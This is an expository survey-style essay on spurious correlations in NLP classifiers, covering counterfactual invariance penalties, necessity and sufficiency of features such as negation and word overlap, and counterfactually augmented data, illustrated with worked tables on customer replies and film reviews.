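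A predictor that matched all four cells would give polite replies an average score of 0.70 and blunt ones 0.40. With Z as tone, the marginal penalty would apply to this gap. A predictor that gave 0.70 to every correct reply and 0.40 to every incorrect one would average 0.55 on both tones, with the same spread of scores, so it would incur no penalty. It would also be counterfactually invariant to tone, because a polite rewrite doesn't change the facts.

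### Amazon reviews and negation

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT classifiers, mostly using Amazon reviews of clothing and shoes. In the first experiment, the label was whether the star rating was high, and Z was a coin flip that determined which of two meaningless endings the researchers attached to "the" and "and". They selected reviews so that Z agreed with the label only 30% of the time, which made the endings predictive of the label. They could create exact counterfactual pairs by swapping the endings. Since reviewers write to explain their ratings, the conditional penalty was the one that matched the data. It cut the share of predictions that flipped after a swap to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy.

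The second experiment used real words. Z was the star rating, as a stand-in for sentiment, and the label was either whether readers found the review helpful or whether the product was tagged "Clothing". Veitch and colleagues again set the agreement between Z and the label at 30%, then tested the classifiers by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The matching penalty made the predictions less sensitive to these swaps for both labels. For the clothing tags, which are anti-causal, the marginal penalty made the classifier *more* sensitive.

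Classifiers trained without a penalty were much less accurate on reviews where the association was weaker or reversed. When Z agreed with the helpfulness label 80% of the time, the classifier did worse than chance. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

The third test used MNLI, where sentences containing words such as "not" are often labelled contradictions. Veitch and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst. The conditional penalty greatly improved this accuracy with little loss in overall accuracy, but the marginal penalty did not improve it.

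Asking for invariance to negation makes sense under the anti-causal graph, even though inserting "not" into a sentence usually changes what it implies or contradicts. In this graph, as with SNLI, annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so changing Z means imagining that the annotator had expressed the *same* label without a negation word, perhaps by writing "the dog is awake" instead of "the dog is not asleep". If the text caused the label instead, deleting "not" could change both, and few people would want a classifier to ignore that.

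The researchers planted or strengthened the associations in the Amazon experiments, and BERT is small by later standards. The need to match the penalty to the graph may also be specific to this method. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, used Veitch and colleagues' causal terms but a different technique, one that favours patterns that hold equally well across several training sets. They planted shortcuts in three datasets through confounding, through selection, or by letting the label generate the shortcut. When they reversed the shortcuts in the test data, their technique beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and source, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. They concluded that the source of a shortcut mattered less than whether its strength varied between the training sets, but they trained only the last layer of a small language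 model, and it is unclear whether the finding would hold for a fully trained one.

### Matching the signature without being invariant

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. A signature describes how a model's scores are distributed over many texts, while invariance requires each text's score to stay the same when the feature changes.

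Suppose that half the replies in each tone are about refunds and half are about deliveries. A classifier could pass only polite replies about refunds and blunt replies about deliveries. It would pass exactly half the replies in each tone, so its output would be independent of tone and the marginal penalty would be zero. But rewriting any reply in the other tone would reverse the classifier's output.

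Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that the gap is general. For a classifier with two possible outputs, no set of independences limits how often its output would change with Z, so adding more independence tests does not close the gap.

They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use nothing affected by Z. If Z affects every variable, only a constant predictor is invariant. In the table above, tone doesn't affect correctness, so an invariant predictor can still use correctness. A broader Z, such as the writer's first language, might affect nearly every sentence, and strict invariance might then require a classifier that ignores the text.

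These proofs show what is possible, but ordinary training has no particular reason to produce the perverse classifier. In Veitch and colleagues' experiments, the matching penalty did make predictions more stable. In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) also found a way to guarantee a weaker invariance, in which changing Z leaves the *distribution* of outputs the same among cases that match on chosen observations. The guarantee requires a known causal graph and data on the right background variables. It also assumes that the observed data determine certain hidden influences exactly, which they admit is a strong and untestable assumption. In their simulations, where they could calculate the true counterfactuals, training to reduce their penalty brought predictors closer to invariance.

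The signature can also fail in the opposite way, by counting against a classifier that is already invariant. In the earlier version of the reply example, careful writers tended to be polite and raters ignored tone. A classifier that scored replies only on how careful their content was would give 0.8 to careful writers' replies and 0.3 to hasty writers' replies, whatever their tone. Because most polite replies come from careful writers, its average score would still be 0.70 for polite replies and 0.40 for blunt ones, and the marginal penalty would apply. The conditional penalty would also apply, because among replies marked good, the average would be about 0.76 for polite ones and 0.50 for blunt ones.

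But carefulness affects both tone and content. Veitch and colleagues use graphs that exclude a common cause of Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, and they name this as the main limitation of their work. When such a cause exists, their method discards more information than necessary. Fawkes and Evans give a more general signature that handles the example correctly because it compares polite and blunt replies separately for careful and hasty writers. To use it, someone has to suspect that carefulness matters and record it.

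### Choosing Z

All of this takes Z as given. Veitch and colleagues judge Z irrelevant when they introduce it as information that "should not influence predictions".

In the table above, we treated tone as Z, which is right for a company that wants to find factually correct replies. If we instead let Z be factual correctness, a predictor that scores every polite reply 0.70 and every blunt one 0.40 is counterfactually invariant to Z. Changing a delivery date from right to wrong, for example, doesn't change its score, and the marginal penalty is zero. The counts in the table stay the same if we swap tone and correctness, and if we treat scores above one half as "good", the tone-based and correctness-based predictors each match the raters' labels on 130 of the 200 replies. The equation, the penalty and the accuracy therefore give us no reason to prefer one choice of Z to the other.

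The second predictor might suit a tool that coaches staff on courtesy. If the company wants replies that are fit to send, neither feature should be Z.

Veitch and colleagues make a similar switch in their experiments. The star rating is the label in the first Amazon experiment and Z in the second, so the first classifier should detect sentiment and the second should ignore it. Genre, which is Z in their example about film ratings, is the label in one of Grunenwald and colleagues' datasets, where the task is to tell thrillers from romances. These choices are consistent because the tasks differ.

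Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. They write that whether a dependence is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement that must be made by each analyst", and that whether it is reasonable to use genre to predict sentiment depends on the application. James Woodward made a related point about causal relationships in 2003. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) quotes him as writing that when we call a relation invariant, "we have said something incomplete" until we specify the changes under which it holds.

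Their definition of a *purely spurious* association might seem to make the choice unnecessary. The association between Y and Z is purely spurious if, once we know Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, the rest of the text gives no further information about Y. The idea is that the unaffected part would be enough to estimate Y if Y and Z had no non-causal link. When raters ignore tone, the correlation between politeness and the label "good" meets this condition.

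But the formula also counts some associations as purely spurious that the name seems to exclude. In the four-cell table, a reply consists only of its tone and its correctness. If Z is tone, then Z and the unaffected part together determine the whole reply, so the reply can add no further information about the label. The association between tone and "good" therefore counts as purely spurious, even though the raters plainly reward courtesy. By the same reasoning, so does the association between correctness and "good". Real texts vary in more ways than this, and the condition would fail if raters responded to degrees of warmth that a two-valued Z missed.

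In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) state the idea more strictly, saying that intervening on either variable does not affect the other. This is close to Simon's sense of "spurious". It can't be used to determine whether courtesy is relevant to the task, so someone still has to choose Z.

The causal graph is also an assumption, but one that evidence can count against. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends that researchers record the causal direction when they collect data, so that later users don't have to guess it. Even when the direction is known, the details can be uncertain. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) considers two ways a review's emotions might determine its overall sentiment. In one, the sentiment is the average over all the sentences. In the other, it is the average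 of the most intense sentence and the last one. A mild sentence in the middle affects the label in the first account but usually not in the second. Research on how people judge reviews could favour one account over the other, but it couldn't show whether a company should care about courtesy.

Once a developer has chosen Z and the right graph, further results follow without any more judgments of relevance. Veitch and colleagues prove one such result for new data in which the confounding or selection changes but the causal relations and the proportions of the labels stay the same. In the anti-causal case, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected error on the training distribution also has the lowest expected error of any invariant predictor on the new one. In the causal direction, the result requires extra conditions, including that the association be purely spurious. This guarantee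 is substantial because the developer needs no examples from the new setting.

### Fairness and mislabelled data

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different protected class, such as another race or sex. If A is the protected class, the condition is f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)), which is counterfactual invariance with A in place of Z. The reasons for choosing A are legal and ethical, and come from outside machine learning.

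The signatures then correspond to two standards of fairness. If f(X) is independent of A, the predictor satisfies *demographic parity*: it gives positive predictions at the same rate in every group. If f(X) is independent of A given Y, it satisfies *equalized odds*: among people with the same label, that rate is the same in every group. A predictor generally cannot satisfy both. Veitch and colleagues suggest that the causal graph could determine which standard to apply, but leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

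Anthis and Veitch develop the connection with the example of predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. The dataset records only crimes that were reported and prosecuted. Suppose race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted but not whether a person commits one. Then the recorded label depends on race, although the true label does not. Anthis and Veitch treat this as *measurement error* and show that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity in this case.

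Customer replies have the same structure if the company wants factual correctness and the raters reward courtesy, because tone then affects the recorded label but not the intended one. Anthis and Veitch prove that, in certain cases of selection, a fair predictor is also the most accurate one on unbiased data. They find no simple conditions that guarantee this under measurement error, because the dataset lacks the true labels. Making a classifier invariant to tone happens to work in the four-cell table, where a cutoff of one half then identifies every correct reply. If the raters had also rewarded length, the classifier could have learned to favour long replies even if it were invariant to tone, and someone would have had to notice and add length to Z.

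In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply Veitch and colleagues' definition to reward models and make length Z in this way. Their graph has an arrow directly from length to people's recorded preferences, to represent bias in those preferences. They say that their method separates true causality from spurious relationships, but they explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes to be true.

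It isn't always clear what the other half of a counterfactual pair should be. Wang and colleagues note how hard it is to turn a response of length 100 into its counterpart of length 50. Anthis and Veitch raise a deeper difficulty when they imagine a Black defendant, Bob, and ask what he would be like if he were White. His parents might have been White, or his grandparents as well, and he might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one. Each version gives the classifier different information. Anthis and Veitch do not try to settle which version is right, so in such cases choosing A is not enough to determine what invariance requires.

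### The cost of discarding the shared part

Even when everyone agrees that Z should not affect the prediction, invariance may discard a useful feature. Suppose that "hilarious" appears in a film review exactly when the film is a comedy *and* the reviewer liked it. The word guarantees a favourable review in every dataset with the same causal structure. But it belongs to the shared part of the text, since both genre and opinion affect it. If the same reviewer had liked a horror film equally well, the word would be missing, so a classifier that is invariant to genre has to ignore it.

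This is a version of the example behind one of Veitch and colleagues' theorems. They prove that the predictor with the best worst-case performance across all datasets that share the causal structure is not always the invariant predictor, because the invariant predictor excludes the shared part "even when this information is useful in every domain". The two predictors are the same if the conditions for the earlier guarantee hold, the association is purely spurious, and each value of Z occurs with more than one label.

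Grunenwald and colleagues found a related drawback in film reviews to which other researchers had added actors' names. In the training data, Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in favourable reviews and Adam Sandler's in unfavourable ones. With ordinary training, names that suggested the wrong label lowered accuracy by 18.6 percentage points. A strong penalty reduced this drop to 4.9 points, though Grunenwald and colleagues warn that opposite effects in the two classes partly cancel out in that figure. Overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%, and accuracy on reviews without added names fell from 75.9% to 71.6%, so the penalty seems to have suppressed more than the model's use of the names. With a weaker penalty, misleading names still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, but overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

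Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and Quinzan and colleagues write that the strength of the penalty "cannot be selected in a data-driven fashion". They recommend choosing the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, such as 5%, and then using the strongest penalty that keeps the drop within that limit.

A developer could instead try to keep the useful effects of Z and remove the rest. For helpfulness votes, enthusiasm might count where it leads a reviewer to add useful detail, but not where it only makes the review sound cheerful. Fairness researchers have proposed definitions that distinguish between causal paths like these. Quinzan and colleagues prefer not to use them, partly because it can be hard to say which paths are "allowed" and which are "disallowed". Full invariance avoids that decision only by disallowing every path from Z to the prediction, including the one through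 useful detail.

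## Can a feature be called spurious and still be needed for the right label?

It makes sense to have a classifier ignore a feature that doesn't affect the correct label. But negation, one of the features researchers most often call spurious, does affect it. "The film is good" and "the film is not good" deserve different labels, and a classifier that ignores "not" can't label both correctly. Eisenstein uses a small artificial language to compare the statistical test, whether a word alone predicts the label, with the causal test, whether changing the word would change the label.

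### A language with three slots

Every sentence in this language has a target, a linking verb and an adjective phrase, as in "the pizza is delicious". The target is pizza or sushi, the verb is plain ("is") or negated ("isn't"), and the adjective is positive or negative. The label is favourable or unfavourable and depends only on the verb and the adjective, so "is delicious" and "isn't disgusting" are favourable, while "is disgusting" and "isn't delicious" are unfavourable.

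A number α, between −1 and 1, links the targets to the labels. A sentence is about pizza and favourable with probability (1 + α)/4, and about pizza and unfavourable with probability (1 − α)/4, so

P(favourable | pizza) = (1 + α)/2.

If α is 0.2, 60% of the sentences about pizza are favourable. "Pizza" therefore predicts a favourable label, although replacing it with "sushi" never changes the label. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α might be −0.2, and only 40% of the sentences about pizza would be favourable.

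Two more numbers set how often sentences are negated. β₊ is the share of favourable sentences that have a plain verb, and β₋ is the share of unfavourable sentences that do. If β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.8, then 200 sentences, half of them favourable, should divide as follows.

| Verb and adjective | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| is delicious | 90 | 0 |
| isn't disgusting | 10 | 0 |
| is disgusting | 0 | 80 |
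| isn't delicious | 0 | 20 |

"Is" occurs in 170 sentences, of which 90 are favourable, so it predicts a favourable label correctly 53% of the time. "Delicious" occurs in 110 sentences, of which 90 (82%) are favourable. "Isn't" occurs in 30, of which 20 (67%) are unfavourable.

All these words fail Gardner and colleagues' statistical test, even though the writers aren't biased in any ordinary sense and just use negation more often when they complain. Both slots pass the test only if β₊ and β₋ are both 0.5. Each row of the table would then contain 50 sentences, and neither the verb nor the adjective would predict the label on its own, but changing either one would still reverse it. The statistical test can therefore flag a word that doesn't affect the label, such as "pizza", and pass one that does, such as "isn't". Eisenstein adds that a larger grammar would need more such coincidences, so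 words that predict nothing should be extremely rare in real language.

He worries most about words like "pizza", because groups of people are more likely to differ in how often they say things than in what their words mean. This also gives some support to Gardner and colleagues. "Delicious" predicts a favourable label at 0.82 only because negation is rare, and a program that relied on the word alone would do badly with reviewers who like understatement.

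Telling the two kinds of correlation apart requires knowing which words affect the label. Eisenstein doubts that anyone could write a complete causal model of a real language, but thinks people can supply parts of one. For example, they know that changing an actor's name should not change the sentiment of a film review, even if some actors mostly appear in good films. He considers this domain knowledge indispensable, and the language he constructs depends on it too, because he stipulates that the target doesn't affect the label. Facts about food and English make this reasonable for "delicious" but not for "cold", which is praise for a beer and a complaint about a pizza.

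Eisenstein's last observation is harder to settle with facts. Researchers became suspicious of negation because it predicts the label "contradiction" so well. In his artificial language, however, the verb and the adjective have equal status, since both affect the label and both usually predict it. If a designer sets β₊ and β₋ to 0.9, the verb predicts nothing and "delicious" predicts a favourable label with probability 0.9. If β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.1, "delicious" predicts nothing and "is" predicts a favourable label with probability 0.9. Neither test gives a reason to prefer either setting. Singling out negation, he writes, "requires additional justification". He suggests that if a program must do many tasks, we might want each word to inform only a few labels. "Delicious" would fit this preference better than "not", which matters to almost every task.

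### Needed but not enough

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers use "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. A classifier should ignore the first kind, such as the film title "Titanic" in sentiment analysis. It needs the second kind, such as the word "not" in inference tasks like MNLI, but shouldn't rely on it alone.

To separate the two, they use a pair of probabilities from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Let w be a feature, y a label and c the rest of the text. Write w′ for anything other than w in the same place, and Y for the text's actual label. Y(w) and Y(w′) are the labels that the text would have with w and with w′. The *probability of necessity* is

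PN = P(Y(w′) ≠ y | w, c, Y = y),

the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if something else replaced the feature. The *probability of sufficiency* is

PS = P(Y(w) = y | w′, c, Y ≠ y),

the chance that a text with neither the feature nor the label would gain the label if someone put the feature in. Averaging over contexts gives a single value of each for the feature. Joshi and colleagues then define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS.

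We can calculate both probabilities for the 200 customer replies, in the version where raters prefer politeness. Rewriting the 100 polite replies bluntly would reduce the number marked "good" from 70 to 40. If politeness never counts against a reply, 30 of the 70 good replies would lose their label, so PN is about 0.43. Rewriting the blunt replies politely would give the label to 30 of the 60 that lack it, so PS is 0.5. In the version where careful writers happen to be polite and raters ignore tone, both probabilities are zero, although the totals are the same.

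"Titanic" usually has a PN and PS of zero, because adding or removing it doesn't affect the sentiment. There are exceptions, such as "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". For "not", Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but wouldn't without "not". They conclude that "not" has a high PN and a low PS. They call such features necessary, and features like "Titanic" irrelevant. Since their measure of spuriousness depends only on PS, a feature can be highly spurious and still be needed for the right label.

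Eisenstein's language gives a reason to doubt the claim that "not" has a low PS. Every favourable sentence without negation in that language has the form "is delicious", and negating the verb makes it unfavourable. The PS of "isn't" for an unfavourable label is therefore 1 and its spuriousness is 0, even though a third of the sentences containing "isn't" are favourable. Those sentences have the form "isn't disgusting", and the formula leaves them out because they would already be unfavourable without the negation.

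In real inference data, the answer is probably somewhere in between. Adding "not" to a hypothesis that the premise implies will usually produce a contradiction, while adding it to a neutral hypothesis will usually leave it neutral. If the two kinds of hypothesis are equally common, PS would be about one half. Joshi and colleagues estimate PN by experiment, but not PS. They argue that word overlap between two sentences is not fully sufficient for "entailment" because many sentence pairs with high overlap have other labels. So a program can't rely on overlap alone, which is the practical concern, but this doesn't measure what would happen if someone added overlap to a pair that lacked it.

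### Testing and training with needed features

Developers should test a classifier differently for irrelevant and necessary features. If a feature is irrelevant, they can use a stress test, which changes the feature and checks that the output stays the same. This doesn't suit necessary features, because changing one often should change the output. Testers instead collect texts that share the feature but have different labels.

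HANS, a test set from 2019, does this for word overlap. It contains pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise often does not imply the hypothesis. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". Joshi and colleagues trained two classifiers on MNLI and tested them on HANS and on MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise. Both classifiers labelled over 96% of the entailed pairs correctly in each set, but their accuracy on the non-entailed pairs varied widely.

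| Classifier | Non-entailed pairs in HANS | Non-entailed, high-overlap pairs in MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

HANS alone would suggest that RoBERTa relies heavily on overlap, while the MNLI pairs suggest that it hardly does. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also tests constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "probably". A classifier may fail on HANS because it treats overlap as proof of entailment, because it has not learned the passive, or for both reasons.

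More recent work with the same kinds of classifier has reduced these errors but not eliminated them. Ravuru and Srivastava trained classifiers alongside a small model that was given only suspect features, such as overlap and negation, so that the main classifier would learn from the rest of the text. This raised overall accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for the smaller RoBERTa-base.

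Joshi and colleagues also compared ways of reducing a classifier's reliance on overlap and on a double exclamation mark, an irrelevant feature that they added to some of the MNLI hypotheses. They first balanced the data so that neither feature predicted the label. Classifiers trained on pairs with exclamation marks did about as well on pairs without them, and vice versa. But classifiers trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailed ones. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs seem to require different knowledge, which balancing the labels doesn't teach. For example, a classifier may need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week" to label a high-overlap pair, and that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place to label a low-overlap one.

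They then tried to erase the features from RoBERTa's internal representation of the text by repeatedly finding a direction that reveals the feature and removing that direction. Erasing the exclamation marks made little difference to accuracy. Erasing overlap took about 300 rounds and greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs that were not entailed. Erasing negation had an effect between these two, with accuracy holding up better at first but eventually falling suddenly.

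This also helps explain a puzzling earlier finding that debiasing can make a spurious feature easier to recover from a classifier's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier that learns to treat "not good" as a unit still has to represent "not". After they balanced the data by dropping examples, their measure of how easily they could recover the exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the measure for overlap barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. Another debiasing method made the exclamation marks slightly easier to recover.

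An artificial mark at the end of a sentence differs from word overlap in many ways, so these comparisons can't show that necessity explains the results. A simpler experiment by Joshi and colleagues is more convincing. They trained small networks on sequences of ten symbols, where the label depended on whether the first two symbols matched. In one version the symbol "2" had no effect on the label, and in the other its presence reversed the label. As they weakened the correlation between "2" and the label, the symbol became harder to recover in the first version but remained easy to recover in the second.

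### Which replacements, and whose labels?

To calculate PN, someone has to decide what may replace the feature. For example, Joshi and colleagues list four edits that reduce the overlap between the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the entailed hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor".

| Edited hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The teacher paid the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor | Neutral |
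| The actor paid the guard | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | Entailment |

PN is 0.75 if these four edits are equally likely, but zero if editors make only changes like the last one. Joshi and colleagues choose a random word that fits the context, which will rarely be a synonym, so they conclude that overlap has a high PN.

They also tried this on 20 randomly chosen examples, using a language model to fill in the replacement words and labelling the results themselves. They estimated a PN of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for punctuation. With so few examples we can't say whether negation or overlap is more necessary, but both differ clearly from punctuation.

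Ravuru and Srivastava reach the opposite verdict on the same two features, calling negation and overlap "logically independent" of the inference relation. The disagreement comes partly from the replacements they allow. They instructed GPT-4o to remove the feature without changing the label, and a second language model rejected edits that failed to do so. For example, "She doesn't like it" might become "She dislikes it". If only such replacements are allowed, every feature has a PN of zero by construction. Joshi and colleagues' estimate concerns how negation affects a sentence's meaning, while this procedure concerns the choice of words to express a given meaning. A classifier should respond to the effect on meaning and ignore the choice of words, so the two verdicts are compatible, but only if "negation" no longer refers to both.

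When Ravuru and Srivastava used such edits to remove negation words from the hypotheses, a classifier's predicted probability of "contradiction" fell by about 8 percentage points on average, although the edits were supposed to preserve the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited inference pairs and found that 45 kept their label. The other five were borderline, with changes such as "never" to "rarely", and on a more lenient reading, all 50 kept their label. If one edit in ten does change the label, and the classifier correctly changes its answer in those cases, those edits could account for much of the 8-point drop.

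Who labels the edited texts also matters. Ravuru and Srivastava tested their second language model on inference pairs that researchers had selected because people disagreed about them, with 100 human labels for each pair. The model agreed with the majority 80.3% of the time. The human labels for some pairs were almost evenly split, so a word's PN could depend on which few people labelled the edits.

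### Estimates made with language models

Researchers have since calculated necessity and sufficiency on a larger scale, but usually for something other than the correct label. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) calculates them from a BERT classifier's own outputs as its internal features are switched off one at a time. The paper defines a spurious feature as one without a causal connection to the label and counts negation as an example, which is hard to reconcile with a PN of 0.8. Its method raised accuracy from 67.9% to 75.2% on the group of MNLI pairs where the classifier did worst, while overall accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.7%. But the method did not determine which groups to look at, because the benchmark already treated negation as spurious.

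*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies the two probabilities to the steps a language model writes before answering a question. A step is necessary to the extent that replacing it with a different step would lead to a wrong answer. This avoids the problem of who labels the result, but only because the correct answers are already known.

The clearest evidence about replacements comes from *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked eight recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families either to recommend a financial adviser or to rate a prompt's risk from 1 to 5, and to name the three features that had influenced them most. In one comparison, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, they replaced the part of the prompt that the model had named first. The rating changed in 70.6% of trials on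 average when the replacement expressed a different kind of risk, and in 31.1% when it expressed the same kind in other words.

Both figures estimate the same feature's PN, but one is more than twice the other. Pawar and colleagues therefore say that their scores must be interpreted relative to the change being tested. They also found that asking a model what influenced it is no substitute for changing the text. In the adviser task, 57.6% of the responses omitted a feature with a higher PN than at least one of the three the model had named. A developer can use these figures to learn which features are needed for a model's own answer, but not which are needed for the correct answer, because the figures don't measure whether the model's decisions were right.

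### Does the division avoid the judgment?

If we read the definition strictly, any feature with a PS below 1 is spurious. Joshi and colleagues admit that this may be too strict, because it would make nearly every feature in language spurious, much as Gardner and colleagues' view does. They suggest counting a feature as non-spurious if its PS is high, but someone then has to choose the threshold.

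PN has a similar weakness when a text contains several signs of the same label. If a long review praises a film in ten different ways, replacing "brilliant" with "dreadful" might leave it favourable overall. Adding "brilliant" to a long complaint might leave the complaint unfavourable. In long reviews "brilliant" could therefore have a low PN and a low PS, which would put it in the same category as "Titanic", though few people would call it irrelevant to sentiment. We could avoid this result by treating all the words of praise as one feature, but we would group them because we already know the label is about praise.

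Ravuru and Srivastava appeal to this kind of knowledge when they exempt sentiment words, arguing that these words are what the task measures. Their list for film reviews includes "stupid", yet for detecting toxic comments they count derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" as spurious. One could defend this, since a comment can be toxic without an insult and a classifier should recognize that. But one could equally say that insults are what a toxicity label measures, just as praise and complaint are what a sentiment label measures.

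The formulas also don't specify which label Y stands for. The values of 0.43 and 0.5 for politeness are for the labels the raters recorded. For the intended label, the values depend on what "good" means. If "good" means factually correct, both would be zero. If it means fit to send, politeness might be necessary but not sufficient, like the word "not".

Words for social groups can also be called spurious and still be needed for the right label. Balkir, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measure how much hate speech classifiers depend on words for women and Muslims. If such a word is highly sufficient for the label a classifier gives, they take the classifier to be oversensitive to it. But in openly hateful sentences they also treat low necessity as a fault, since it suggests that the label depends too little on whom the sentence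 attacks. They also train classifiers on the broader label "abusive". If someone replaced "Muslims" with "my neighbours" in a hateful sentence, it might no longer be hate speech but could still be abusive, in which case "Muslims" would be necessary for the hate speech label but irrelevant to the abuse label.

The division is still useful, because it replaces a vague question about a whole feature with specific questions about edited texts. People may be unsure whether negation is spurious, but nearly all of them can say whether "The differential will grow" contradicts its premise. For inference, then, the remaining judgment is mostly a matter of understanding English, which is not enough to decide whether a blunt but accurate reply is still "good".

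## Who decides the label when a text is edited?

If people can say how a small edit changes a label, researchers can ask them to make many such edits and train a classifier on the results. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers on an online marketplace to edit film reviews and sentence pairs so that their labels changed. They use "spurious" in a causal sense close to Simon's, but they looked at which words the workers changed rather than listing the spurious features beforehand. The resulting *counterfactually augmented data* combine the original texts with the edited versions, which have different labels.

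### How workers rewrote reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton took 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them favourable, and gave each one to two workers. They asked the workers to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. They then chose one revision of each review at random, which left 2,440 pairs.

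Workers reversed reviews in many ways. One changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", another put sarcastic quotation marks around "realistic", and another raised a rating from 3 out of 10 stars to 8.

For the inference data, workers took pairs from SNLI and rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels. In a separate task, workers did the same with the premise. Three other workers then checked each new pair, and the researchers settled the cases where the three disagreed. They discarded about 9% of the data. Some of the labels are still debatable. For example, "A woman is cutting something with scissors" implies that a woman uses a tool. A worker changed the premise to "A woman is reading something about scissors" and the label became contradiction, but it could just as easily be neutral, since people can read and use tools at the same time.

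The table shows the accuracy of two kinds of classifier on original and revised reviews. The simpler one, a support vector machine (SVM), gives each word a fixed weight.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
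| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

An SVM trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned, among other things, to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones, and workers had left those words in place when they reversed the reviews' sentiment. Training on both versions fixed most of this problem, but it lowered accuracy on original reviews by one to two points compared with training on the same number of originals. BERT trained on both versions also did better on reviews from Amazon, by about five points, and Yelp, by about four.

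The best-known result for inference concerns a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. It labelled 69% of the original test pairs correctly when trained on 500,000 SNLI pairs, and 44% when trained on 8,300 augmented pairs. Always choosing the most common label would give about 35%. Training on 8,300 unedited pairs gave 60.2%, so editing accounts for about 16 points of the 25-point drop, and the smaller training set accounts for the rest. The design also guarantees some drop, because three of the five versions of each pair share the same hypothesis but have different labels, so the hypothesis alone can't reveal the answer for those three.

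### Words that editors leave alone

The effect on "horror" does not depend on what the word means. If 100 reviews contain it, 80 of them unfavourable, and workers reverse the sentiment of all 100 without touching the word, then 20 of the revisions are unfavourable and 80 are favourable. In the pooled data, "horror" occurs 100 times under each label. In general, if a share *p* of a word's original occurrences have some label, a share 1 − *p* of the revised ones do, and the average of the two is one half. Gardner and colleagues' z statistic for the word is then exactly zero.

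If there are two labels, each original has one revision, and every edit flips the label, then any word the editors never add or remove appears equally often with both labels. Which words look uninformative therefore depends on the editing policy.

How an editor changes a customer reply depends on the instruction. Suppose a company's refunds always take five days, and two editors are given the reply "Refunds take five days, so stop asking." Both must avoid unnecessary changes. One is told to change whether the reply is factually correct, and writes "Refunds take two days, so stop asking." The other is told to change whether it is fit to send, and writes "Refunds take five days, so please bear with us."

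| Phrase | Labels when "good" means correct | Labels when "good" means fit to send |
|---|---|---|
| "five days" | good | good, not good |
| "two days" | not good | does not occur |
| "stop asking" | good, not good | not good |
| "please bear with us" | does not occur | good |

Under the first instruction, "stop asking" occurs once with each label, and a classifier trained on many such pairs would learn to disregard rudeness. Under the second, "five days" looks uninformative instead. Both editors did their jobs properly and understood the English. A polite reply that promised a refund in two days would also be unfit to send, but the second pair doesn't show this because the editor changed only the tone, which was enough to change the label.

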